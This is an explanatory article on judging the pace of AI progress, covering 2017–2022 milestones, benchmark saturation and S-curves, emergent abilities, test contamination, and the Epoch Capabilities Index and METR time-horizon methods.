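# Judging the pace of AI progress over short periods

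## What a claim about the pace of AI progress says

The pace of AI progress is the rate at which AI systems gain abilities. Researchers can't measure it directly, so they infer it from test results, the length of tasks that systems can complete, the amount of computation developers use, and the amount that better methods save. The years 2017 to 2022 are a convenient case to study. They begin with the transformer, a new design for neural networks, and end with the release of the chatbot ChatGPT, and published papers document most of what happened in between.

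"AI progressed quickly from 2017 to 2022" is too incomplete for evidence to confirm or refute. It has a window (the dates between which something happened), but it lacks a quantity (what grew), a unit (how to count the growth) and a comparison (quick relative to what). *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, contains a complete claim. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single capability score estimated from a model's results on many tests, grew almost twice as fast over the latest two years of data as over the two years before. The quantity is the capability of the best model, the unit is index points per year, and the comparison is with the earlier two years. Because these parts are stated, a critic can make a specific objection, such as that an index point means something different at the top of the scale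 than lower down.

### The basic terms

Most of these systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training is the process of setting those numbers. The network makes a prediction, a procedure measures the error and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce it, and this repeats many times. A language model is a network trained to predict text, usually the next token (a word or part of a word).

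The loss measures how badly a language model predicts text. For one token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and the loss on a text is the average over its tokens. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better for both. At a perplexity of 20, the model is as uncertain as if 20 tokens were equally likely.

Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that training takes. For a language model with N parameters trained on D tokens of text, C ≈ 6ND. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) use this approximation in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* to combine model size and data into one figure. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models.

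### How a transformer works

Before 2017 the standard language model was a recurrent network, usually an LSTM (long short-term memory). An LSTM processes text one step at a time, because at each position it computes a list of numbers that summarises the text so far, and it needs the summary from the previous position to do so. Error correction during training must also go step by step, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, so training time grows in proportion to the length of the text, however many processors are available.

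In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) removed the word-by-word chain and kept only attention, which earlier networks had used as an add-on. For each word, the network computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To update a word's representation, it compares the word's query with the keys of the words in the text, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. In "the dog chased the ball until it got tired", the representation of "it" can draw mostly on "dog". No comparison depends on the result at the previous word, so a chip can do them all at once as one large matrix multiplication. A position signal added to each word preserves the word order. During training the whole text is already available, so the network can make predictions for every position in parallel, with a mask that hides the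 later words. When it writes new text, it still has to produce one token after another. The number of comparisons, however, grows with the square of the text's length.

### The events of 2017 to 2022

Vaswani and colleagues, most of them at Google, introduced the transformer in June 2017 as a system for translation. On an English-to-German test, it scored 28.4 BLEU, more than 2 points above the best earlier systems. BLEU measures overlap with human translations. The larger of their two models trained for three and a half days on eight graphics processors.

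In October 2018, *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced a transformer, also from Google, trained on books and Wikipedia to predict the 15% of tokens that were hidden. A short second round of training, called fine-tuning, then adapted it to each task. The larger version had 340 million parameters and scored 80.5 on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks on which OpenAI's transformer GPT had scored 72.8.

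OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) describes it as a direct scale-up of GPT, with 1.5 billion parameters and trained on 40 gigabytes of web text. GPT-2 set records on several language-modelling datasets without any training on them. Its scores on question answering, summarisation and translation were far from the best, by OpenAI's account.

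GPT-3 followed in May 2020 with 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier dense language model (one that uses all its parameters on every token). Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, gave it new tasks by putting a few examples in its input, without further training. It correctly answered 71.2% of the questions in a trivia benchmark, matching or beating fine-tuned models that also worked without reference documents. It still struggled on ANLI, a benchmark that tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another.

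That same summer, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 competed in CASP14, a blind contest to predict proteins' three-dimensional shapes. Its median error was 0.96 ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångström). The next best method had a median error of 2.8 ångström. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, July 2021) describes the method, which combines attention with other components designed around the geometry and evolution of proteins.

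*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, March 2022) compared two DeepMind models trained with similar amounts of compute. The earlier model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The new one, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The 6ND rule (6 × parameters × tokens) gives about 5.0 × 10²³ operations for Gopher and 5.9 × 10²³ for Chinchilla. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, more than seven percentage points above Gopher.

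OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 (HISTORY.com, *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released*, 2025). But OpenAI had fine-tuned it from a model in the GPT-3.5 series that finished training early that year, according to the launch announcement (OpenAI, 2022).

### Quantity, unit, window and comparison

The results OpenAI announced with GPT-2 can support a claim of either a small step or a leap, depending on the quantity and unit chosen. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, GPT-2 raised the record accuracy from 59.23% to 63.24%, a gain of four percentage points. It also cut the record perplexity from 99 to 8.6, a factor of more than eleven, though the two earlier records may belong to different systems. On WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles, the record perplexity fell only from 18.3 to 17.48.

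Some claims start with a measurement of one quantity and end with a conclusion about another. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) starts from a trend that doubles every seven months and concludes that AI systems become over three times more capable each year, and over 1,000 times more capable within six years. The arithmetic is right, since 2^(12/7) is about 3.3 and 2^(72/7) is about 1,250. But the quantity that doubles every seven months is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. A model that completes tasks three times as long is three times as capable only if capability is proportional to task length.

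The forum essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* shows that this assumption leads to an awkward result. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes at a 50% success rate, and its successor Opus 4.6 had one of 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to these minutes, a single version update would have added more capability than the entire previous history of computing. The same update is only about 1.3 doublings of the time horizon. The essay acknowledges that the result is less extreme at an 80% success rate, where the update would have added 40% of all previous capability. This is a strong argument against saying that a model is "three times more capable", but not against the narrower claim that the tasks became three times longer.

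The choice of window also matters, even when nobody disputes the dates. AlphaFold 2 falls in 2020 if it is dated by its contest result and in 2021 if it is dated by its paper. A window that closes in October 2022 leaves out ChatGPT, although the model behind it had existed for months. Such shifts hardly matter over a decade, but moving one large result by a year can noticeably change the average rate over five or six years. The window from 2017 to 2022 also usually starts and ends with famous advances. Choosing the ends of a short period because something striking happened there makes it likely from the start that progress will look fast.

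"Quick" may mean quicker than the same field in earlier years, than another technology or than people expected. Ho and colleagues compared the savings from better training methods with Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Progress can also be measured against the distance still to go. OpenAI listed human accuracy on LAMBADA as at least 95%, so GPT-2's four-point gain closed about a ninth of the gap between the old record and 95%.

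### Four questions about speed

People who discuss pace often mix up four questions: how far capability moved, how fast it moved, whether the speed changed, and whether the speed will last. Let y(t) be the best result at time t on some agreed measure. The distance covered between two dates is y(t₁) − y(t₀), and the average speed is that distance divided by the time elapsed, so two observations are enough to calculate both. Measuring a change in speed takes at least three, because it requires comparing two average speeds. Judging whether the speed will last requires some view of what caused the growth, because there are no observations of the future.

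The third question also depends on the unit. Suppose that y doubles every T years, so that y = y₀ · 2^(t/T). On a linear scale, the curve gets steeper every year and progress seems to accelerate. On a logarithmic scale, the same growth is a straight line, log₂ y = log₂ y₀ + t/T, with slope 1/T. "Exponential" and "steady" can therefore describe the same data. For a quantity that grows by doubling, it is more useful to define acceleration as a shrinking doubling time.

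Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) addresses only the third question, using data mostly from 2023 on. Three of its four measures, among them the logarithm of the time horizon, sped up at about the same time as the arrival of reasoning models, which are trained to write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. A single straight line best fit the fourth measure, an index of machine-learning coding tasks. Whether progress sped up therefore depends on which quantity is measured.

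Even if the answer to the third question is yes, the fourth remains open. The forum post *METR time horizons now 10x/year* uses measurements by the AI evaluation organisation METR to estimate growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. But it predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by reward for successful attempts) takes up a sizeable share of compute spending. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) attributes recent growth to two technologies, base models and reasoning, and concludes that exponential progress will end if new breakthroughs stop coming. The two forecasts depend on different causes, and a curve of past results does not directly show either.

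### Inputs, outputs and price

Compute, data and money are inputs to AI development, and the output is what the resulting models can do. Because inputs are easier to count, people may use them to measure progress in place of the output. Brown and colleagues report that the largest transformer language models grew from 100 million parameters with the first GPT to 175 billion with GPT-3, a 1,750-fold increase in about two years. But judging ability by size would make Chinchilla a step backwards from Gopher, even though it beat Gopher on a large range of tests with a quarter of the parameters.

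Faster growth in inputs does not necessarily produce faster growth in outputs. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) argues that more automation of AI research may be needed just to keep up the current pace. If each gain is harder to find than the last, inputs can accelerate while outputs advance at a constant speed.

A claim about outputs can refer to the best model at any price or the best model at a fixed cost. The best model at any price improves when developers spend more, even if nobody has a new idea, while the best model at a fixed cost improves only when methods or hardware do. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) distinguishes two benefits of greater efficiency. The access effect is that a given level of performance becomes cheaper, so more developers can reach it, and the performance effect is that a given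 investment buys a better model. Chinchilla is an example of the performance effect, with compute in place of money. It was also cheaper to run than Gopher, so a claim about price has to specify whether it means the cost of training or the cost of use.

Even for a fixed amount of training compute, the pace of progress is hard to estimate precisely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for models that outperformed earlier ones trained with similar compute. Its estimates of the gain ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 units a year on its own capability scale, with a median of about 0.4.

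### Agreement on events, disagreement on speed

The same dataset can support both sides of a dispute about pace. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) draws on thousands of workers' evaluations of AI output on tasks from the labour market. It reports that the length of task models can feasibly do doubles about every 2.7 months. It also reports that the share of failures, judged against the quality of an average worker, takes between 2.32 and 3.1 years to halve. The paper describes progress as rapid on both measures and favours the change in success rates as a measure. A reader who saw only the first figure would probably expect AI to transform work much faster than a reader who saw only the second would.

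The same can happen with the years 2017 to 2022. Imagine two people who accept every date and score given above. One looks at the best model, whatever it cost, and counts the new kinds of task it can do. She calls the progress fast, because the period began with a translation system and ended with a program that picks up new tasks from a few examples. The other asks how much performance improved for a fixed amount of training compute. His clearest example is Chinchilla, which scored seven points higher than Gopher on an exam. He also notes that GPT-3, despite its size, still had trouble judging whether one sentence follows from another. He calls the progress moderate and expensive. More facts about the six years would not settle their disagreement, because they are measuring different quantities and holding different things constant.

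## What scores on a single benchmark show about speed

Most evidence about what AI systems can do comes from benchmarks. Researchers run each new model on the same tasks and plot the best score so far against release date. The slope of this curve, in points per year, measures the speed of progress only if a point represents the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale, which is rarely true near the top and bottom.

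### Why the curve is S-shaped

Every benchmark has a floor, the score a system gets without any ability. On a multiple-choice test with four options, guessing gives 25%. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a test with two equally common answers, where accuracy can in principle range from 0% to 100% but in practice starts at 50%.

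A benchmark's ceiling is the best score any system could realistically reach. It is often below 100% because the answer key contains mistakes, and a model loses points on those questions when it answers correctly. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that 6.5% of the questions in the multiple-choice exam MMLU have such errors. A model that knew everything would therefore score roughly 93.5%, plus any points it gained by accidentally matching a wrong answer in the key.

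Between floor and ceiling the curve usually looks like a stretched S. While a model is far too weak for a test, getting better wins it only the few easiest questions. In the middle range, the same improvement wins many questions at once. Near the top, few questions remain to be won. A common formula for this shape, with floor f, ceiling c and underlying ability θ, is

score = f + (c − f) / (1 + e^(−θ)).

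Suppose that a test has a floor of 25% and a ceiling of 95%, and that ability grows by exactly two units every year.

| Year | Ability θ | Score (%) | Gain in points | Error rate (%) | Log-odds of score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 25.2 | | 74.8 | −1.09 |
| 1 | −4 | 26.3 | 1.1 | 73.7 | −1.03 |
| 2 | −2 | 33.3 | 7.1 | 66.7 | −0.69 |
| 3 | 0 | 60.0 | 26.7 | 40.0 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 2 | 86.7 | 26.7 | 13.3 | 1.87 |
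| 5 | 4 | 93.7 | 7.1 | 6.3 | 2.71 |
| 6 | 6 | 94.8 | 1.1 | 5.2 | 2.91 |

Ability grew at the same speed throughout, but someone who saw only the scores would probably think the field made no progress for a year, advanced very quickly in years 3 and 4, and then stalled.

### Error rates and log-odds

One common remedy is to track the error rate, which is 100% minus the score. This makes late gains look larger. A gain of 7.1 points cut errors by only about a tenth in year 2, but by more than half in year 5. But the error rate also stalls as it nears 5%, because 5% of the points are out of reach.

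Another remedy is to convert scores to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the score as a fraction. This stretches both ends of the scale, but the example still doesn't become a straight line. The yearly increases grow from 0.06 to 1.46 and then shrink to 0.20, because the formula uses a floor of 0% and a ceiling of 100% instead of the true floor f and ceiling c. With the true values, ln((score − f) / (c − score)) rises by exactly 2 every year.

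In practice nobody knows the ceiling exactly, and the correction becomes unreliable close to it. If the ceiling is 95% on a test with 1,000 questions, one more correct answer can move the score from 94.8% to 94.9%. That adds about 0.7 to the corrected log-odds, a third of a year's growth in the example.

### Four benchmarks from 2017 to 2022

ImageNet is a collection of over 14 million labelled photographs, and its standard test has 1,000 categories. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which a model's first choice of label is correct. The best system reached about 63% in 2012. *Progressive Neural Architecture Search* (Liu, Zoph and colleagues, December 2017) described a network that reached 82.9%. By late 2021 the record was 90.9%, according to Stanford University's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022*, a yearly survey of the field.

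Whether progress in image recognition slowed after 2017 depends on the unit. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by about 3.9 percentage points a year from 2012 to 2017, but only about 2.0 points a year from 2017 to 2021. The error rate fell from 37% to 17% in the first period and from 17% to 9% in the second, which is a relative cut of about 14% a year in both.

In 2022 the record barely rose in either unit. The AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023) gives a gain of 0.1 points, to 91.0%. That record is for systems trained on additional images. Among systems without extra training data, the best score rose more, from 87.8% to 88.5%.

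The record on GLUE, a language-understanding benchmark released in 2018, passed that year's scores by GPT and BERT and reached 88.4 by July 2019, above the human baseline of 87.1. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) reported both figures and introduced a harder successor with eight tasks. The strongest initial system, built on BERT, scored 71.5 on the new test, compared with 89.8 for humans. Google's T5 model reached 88.9 in October 2019. The record then rose to 91.0 in 2021 and 91.3 in 2022, a gain of 2.4 points in three years after more than 17 in the first.

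Scores on MMLU, which has questions from 57 subjects, moved the other way. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced the benchmark in September 2020 in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*. Most models they tested scored close to 25%, the score expected from random guessing, and GPT-3 scored 43.9%. Gopher reached 60% in December 2021, Chinchilla beat that in March 2022, and Google's Flan-PaLM held the record at the end of 2022 with 75.2%.

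| Benchmark | Early score | Score in 2022 | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, top-1 | 82.9% (December 2017) | 91.0% | none for top-1; 94.9% for top-5 |
| GLUE | 72.8 (mid-2018) | past the baseline since 2019 | 87.1 |
| SuperGLUE | 71.5 (2019) | 91.3 | 89.8 |
| MMLU | 43.9% (September 2020) | 75.2% | 89.8% (estimate for experts) |

Some human baselines are harder to beat than others. ImageNet's 94.9% is for top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the five best guesses. By late 2021 the best system scored 99.0% on that measure. SuperGLUE's 89.8 comes from crowd workers who had a little practice. MMLU's 89.8% is an estimate of what specialists would score if each answered the questions in their own field. Hendrycks and colleagues also tested ordinary crowd workers on MMLU, who scored 34.5%. Passing the human baseline on SuperGLUE was therefore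 a much smaller achievement than passing it on MMLU would have been.

### How quickly benchmarks saturated

By 2021, researchers had begun to treat the lifespan of benchmarks as evidence of the pace of progress. Kiela and colleagues noted in *Dynabench* (2021) that GLUE's creators had considered solving it "beyond the capability of current transfer learning methods", yet it saturated within a year. *Dynatask* (2022) reported that the older benchmarks MNIST (handwritten digits), Switchboard (telephone speech) and ImageNet took several years to saturate, while the newer SQuAD (reading comprehension), GLUE and SuperGLUE took about one.

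A shorter benchmark lifespan is only weak evidence of faster progress, because lifespan also depends on how far scores had to rise. SuperGLUE launched with a system only 18 points below the human score. It is also hard to say when a benchmark's life ends. T5 came within a point of the human score on SuperGLUE about five months after launch, but no model passed it until around the start of 2021, about twenty months after launch.

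Ott and colleagues collected results for 3,765 benchmarks in language and computer vision from Papers With Code, a website that gathered published scores. Only about half had results from three or more dates. The team then took 1,079 curves of record scores, each with at least five entries over at least a year, and sorted them by shape. Of these, 460 grew more or less continuously, 378 rose early and then went flat, and 241 stayed flat for a while before rising suddenly.

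Ott and colleagues distinguish three reasons a benchmark's curve can go flat: the technology has stopped improving, researchers have lost interest in the test, or scores have reached the ceiling. The curve alone doesn't show which is the cause. Neither does their method, which expresses each gain as a share of the distance between a benchmark's first and last recorded results. Every curve ends at 100% of that distance, whether the last result was near the ceiling or far below it. For language tasks, they found a slight cluster of large gains around 2018 and 2019, and they suggest that abilities may have jumped while the tests still had room to measure the improvement.

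*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examines 60 language benchmarks in current use. For each one, it compares the gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models with the statistical uncertainty of their scores. Its saturation index is e^(−R²), where R is the gap divided by that uncertainty, so the index approaches 1 as the gap becomes small relative to the uncertainty. Twenty-nine benchmarks scored 0.7 or more, which the paper classes as high saturation, and 14 of those scored at least 0.9.

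The count of 29 depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculate uncertainty. To stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating, they treat each test as if it had only the square root of its actual number of questions. Take a test with 10,000 questions on which the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best 90%. With the square root (100 questions), the index is 0.78 and the test counts as highly saturated. With all 10,000 questions, the index is practically zero. When the team used the actual number of questions across their data, the ranking of benchmarks hardly changed (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of them stayed in the same one of five saturation classes. The index also uses the best score so far in place of the ceiling, so five models tied at 40% would count as saturation too. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation and say that a new kind of model may end it.

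Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were already saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, a difference that was not statistically significant. Keeping the test questions private made no measurable difference to saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had private questions.

### How a fast field can look slow

The AI Index reports on 2021 and 2022 both described small yearly gains. On the two versions of SQuAD, the best scores at the end of 2021 were 0.4% and 0.2% higher than a year earlier, and the report described a similar flattening in text summarisation. The report on 2022 found a median improvement of 4% over the past year on the benchmarks it followed, compared with 42.4% since each benchmark's launch. It dropped SQuAD because nobody had set a new record. In the Stanford HAI interview *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (2023), Vanessa Parli of the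 AI Index steering committee said most benchmarks had reached 80–90% accuracy, where "we cannot do much better".

The two medians make the slowdown look larger than it was, because one covers a single year and the other covers several. For a five-year-old benchmark, a total gain of 42.4% is about 7% a year. The gains are also measured relative to the previous score, which makes progress look smaller when scores are already high. ImageNet's rise from 90.9% to 91.0% is a relative gain of about 0.1%, but it removed about 1.3% of the remaining errors.

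The choice of tests probably matters more. A yearly survey needs benchmarks that have been in use for years, and models tend to be near the maximum score on those. Suppose five tests all follow the S-curve from the table above, with ability growing by two units a year on each. If four are in year 6 and one is in year 4, the median gain is 1.1 points, while the newest test gains 26.7. Reporting only the median would make progress look stagnant even though ability grew steadily on every test.

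In 2022, ImageNet's record rose by 0.1 points and SuperGLUE's by 0.3, while MMLU's rose by about 15. The AI Index report that gives these figures also compared how models from three years answered a question about Theodore Roosevelt's achievements as president. GPT-2's answer was mostly gibberish, GPT-3's confused him with Franklin Roosevelt, and ChatGPT's got all but one fact right. A single question is weak evidence, and the comparison exaggerates the contrast because it used the smallest GPT-2 and a GPT-3 model that was not the largest. But SuperGLUE scores were already too high to show a difference of this kind.

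Progress on a benchmark can slow for reasons other than saturation. In visual commonsense reasoning, where a model must answer a question about a picture and choose the right justification, the best score at the end of 2021 was 72, against 85 for humans. The AI Index noted that gains there had become marginal and suggested that further progress might need new techniques. Saturation is an unlikely cause of the slowdown, since the best score was still 13 points below the human one.

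The S-curve can also make progress look too fast. When GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, was released in late 2023, the best model scored 39% and human experts scored 65%. Margondai and colleagues report that models passed the experts within roughly a year, and cite one-year gains of 48.9 points on GPQA and 67.3 points on the programming benchmark SWE-bench. Much of the contrast between these gains and the 4% median for 2022 comes from comparing new tests on the steep part of their curves with old ones at the top, though some acceleration may well have taken place. Researchers can reduce the problem by putting many tests on one scale, but this requires assumptions of its own.

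### Sudden abilities and all-or-nothing scoring

Some scores stay at the floor through several generations of models and then rise sharply. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They plotted scores against training compute and found many such cases. On MMLU, models trained with up to about 10²² operations did no better than guessing, while models trained with a few times 10²³ scored far better. If abilities arrive like this, a few years of flat scores are little help in predicting the next year's score.

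Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring rule creates many of these jumps. Suppose an answer has ten symbols, such as the digits of a long number, and earns a point only if all ten are correct. If the model gets each symbol right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

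| Accuracy per symbol | Wrong symbols per answer | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 4 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 2 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 1 | 34.9% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90.4% |

The middle column falls steadily, by one symbol per row down to the 90% row. The right-hand column stays near zero for the first three rows and then rises sharply. On a 100-question test, the first two rows would usually both give a score of zero.

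Schaeffer and colleagues tested models from the GPT-3 family on arithmetic problems, and found that apparent jumps in ability between smaller and larger models became gradual improvement when they counted wrong symbols instead of wrong answers. With larger test sets, they also found that small models got more answers right than chance would explain. In BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules. One requires an exact match with the reference answer, and the other gives credit only if the model rates the correct option highest. The researchers also made abilities seem to emerge suddenly in image networks by choosing a suitable metric.

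Wei and colleagues had already raised the possibility that exact-match scoring hides gradual gains, so the two sides are closer than their titles suggest. The reply convincingly explains many jumps, but the jumps still matter. A product with one wrong digit is still wrong, so someone who needs correct answers would see a useless tool become useful over a short stretch of progress. The reply also doesn't show that every underlying measure improves smoothly. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) reports tasks on which models stayed at the level of guessing until their loss fell below a certain threshold, even under continuous metrics.

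A jump in an all-or-nothing score is weak evidence that progress sped up at that moment, and an earlier score of zero is equally weak evidence that there was no progress before the jump. Measuring partial credit, or the probability that a model gives to the correct answer, can often show whether progress sped up suddenly or had been steady. Some of the 241 late bursts that Ott and colleagues found may also come from all-or-nothing scoring, though their data isn't enough to confirm it.

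### Leaked questions and tuning to the test

Scores can also rise without any gain in ability. If test questions, or close copies of them, get into a model's training data, which is called contamination, the model can recall answers instead of working them out. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a test's questions, and its successor is no more able but has memorised a fifth of the answers. The successor scores 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 60% = 68%, and the eight-point gain looks like a year of progress. Contamination distorts estimates of speed when it grows from one model to the next, which is likely for a public test because copies of its questions spread across the web over time. If contamination stays constant, it raises scores but has much less effect on how fast they rise.

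*The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) reports a test for memorisation on SWE-bench, a benchmark in which models repair real faults in software projects. The researchers gave models only the written description of a fault, not the code, and asked which file contained it. The best result was 76% for projects in the benchmark but only 53% for projects outside it. Some of the 23-point gap may reflect differences between the projects, but memorisation is the more natural explanation. Finding the file is only one step of a repair, so SWE-bench scores are not necessarily 23 points too high.

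SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked version of the benchmark, also has a defect that lowers scores. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that many of the tasks models often fail have tests that reject correct solutions. Because these tests limit how high scores can go, the benchmark can understate progress as well as overstate it through leaked material.

Developers can also overfit to a test without seeing its answers, by trying many designs and keeping whichever scores best. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) tested for this with a new test set, built by following the original procedure as closely as possible. Existing models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on it. But the newest models had gained more on the new images than on the old ones, and the ranking of models stayed almost the same. If years of tuning had caused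 the drop, those gains should have been smaller on the new images, so Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. ImageNet scores up to 2019 were therefore a poor guide to how well a model would do on new photographs, but they reflected real progress from one model to the next.

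## Putting different tests on one scale

Most benchmarks separate the best models for only a few years, so no single test tracks AI progress from 2017 to 2022, let alone to 2026. Researchers have two main ways to build a longer series. Epoch AI uses benchmark scores to estimate the capability of many models and the difficulty of many benchmarks together, and publishes the result as the ECI. METR bases its time horizons on how long each task takes a skilled person.

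### Stitching benchmarks together

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind set out the method behind the ECI. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)).

C_m is the capability of model m and D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, both on the same scale. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) is the S-curve that scores on a single benchmark tend to follow, with a floor of 0% and a ceiling of 100%. When capability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. The slope α_b is larger when a benchmark's questions are closer in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, scores climb from near 0% to near 100% over a narrow range of capability.

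The researchers observe only the scores, so a program estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes by minimising the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. A small penalty on large values keeps sparse data from producing extreme estimates.

Suppose that an older model took only an easy test and scored 73%, while a newer model took only a hard test and scored 50%. These scores alone are not enough to compare the two models, but a third model links the tests because it took both, scoring 88% on the easy one and 27% on the hard one. If we set the easy test's difficulty to 0 and assume that both tests have a slope of 1, a model's capability is the log-odds of its score on the easy test. That gives 1.0 for the older model and 2.0 for the linking model. The linking model's 27% on the hard test puts its capability 1.0 below that test's difficulty, so the difficulty must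 be 3.0. The newer model scored 50% on the hard test, which means its capability equals the test's difficulty, 3.0.

| Model | Capability | Easy test (D = 0) | Hard test (D = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 1.0 | 73% | 12% (predicted) |
| Linking | 2.0 | 88% | 27% |
| Newer | 3.0 | 95% (predicted) | 50% |

The two-unit gap between the older and newer models depends on the assumed slopes. If the hard test had a slope of 2, the same scores would put its difficulty and the newer model's capability at 2.5, and the gap would shrink to 1.5. A second linking model would show which slope is correct. If it scored 82% on the easy test, it should score 18% on the hard test with a slope of 1, but 12% with a slope of 2. The method therefore needs many models with results on several benchmarks. The researchers dropped every model with results on three or fewer.

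The scores also don't determine where the scale starts or how large a unit is. Adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty changes no prediction. Neither does doubling all capabilities and difficulties while halving all slopes. The researchers therefore give difficulty 0 and slope 1 to WinoGrande, a test of everyday reasoning about which of two things a sentence refers to. One unit is the gain in capability that would raise a WinoGrande score from 50% to 73%. A capability of 0 corresponds to a score of 50%, the same as guessing between two options, so the zero point has no deeper meaning. The ECI uses the same method with different numbers on the axis. These conventions affect a speed in units per year but not the ratio of two speeds.

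The dataset has 179 models, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores. A complete grid would have 6,802 scores, so the method fills in about four fifths of the grid by inference. In the fit, the capability of the best available models rises by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. This yearly rise is about the distance from GPT-4.5 (2.09) to GPT-5 (2.65). The fit uses neither release dates nor training compute, so steady growth over time isn't one of its assumptions. The slope may in fact have changed in 2024.

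### One number for many skills

This method's strongest assumption is that a single number can describe a model's capability. The researchers acknowledge that this is false and ask how much it matters. Predictions based on a single number explain an average of 71% of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. The errors follow a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 does better than its overall capability predicts and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash does worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models do better than predicted and several Claude models do worse. Epoch AI's Greg Burnham analysed almost the same data and found a second dimension, strong coding combined with weak vision and mathematics, which he called "Claudiness".

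Developers choose which skills to improve, and this affects estimates of speed. If they move their effort from skills that the benchmarks miss to skills that the benchmarks cover, the index will rise faster even if overall progress doesn't speed up. The 38 benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning. The weights are also partly arbitrary, since splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence.

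*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* lists further limits. Many scores come from outside sources that tested models with different prompts or amounts of computation. The newest benchmarks probably look harder than they are, because few models have yet scored well on them and scores near the minimum give little information about difficulty.

### From human working time to the time horizon

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long people take to do it, rather than estimating it from AI scores. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that no existing test was both easy enough for GPT-2 and hard enough for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's best model in early 2025. METR therefore combined three sets of tasks. The first has 66 short steps from software work that each take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. The second, HCAST, has longer tasks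 in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The third, RE-Bench, has AI research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures a task's length. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience, on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts only. For attempts of 30, 60 and 120 minutes, the geometric mean is 60 minutes and the ordinary average is 70. For some tasks METR has no reliable timing, so it uses an expert's estimate.

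Next, AI models attempt the same tasks, with software that lets them run commands and use tools. Each model made about eight attempts per task in the original study, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and METR now uses six. For each model, METR fits a curve that relates the probability of success to the task's length t in human time:

P(success) = σ(β (log₂ h − log₂ t)).

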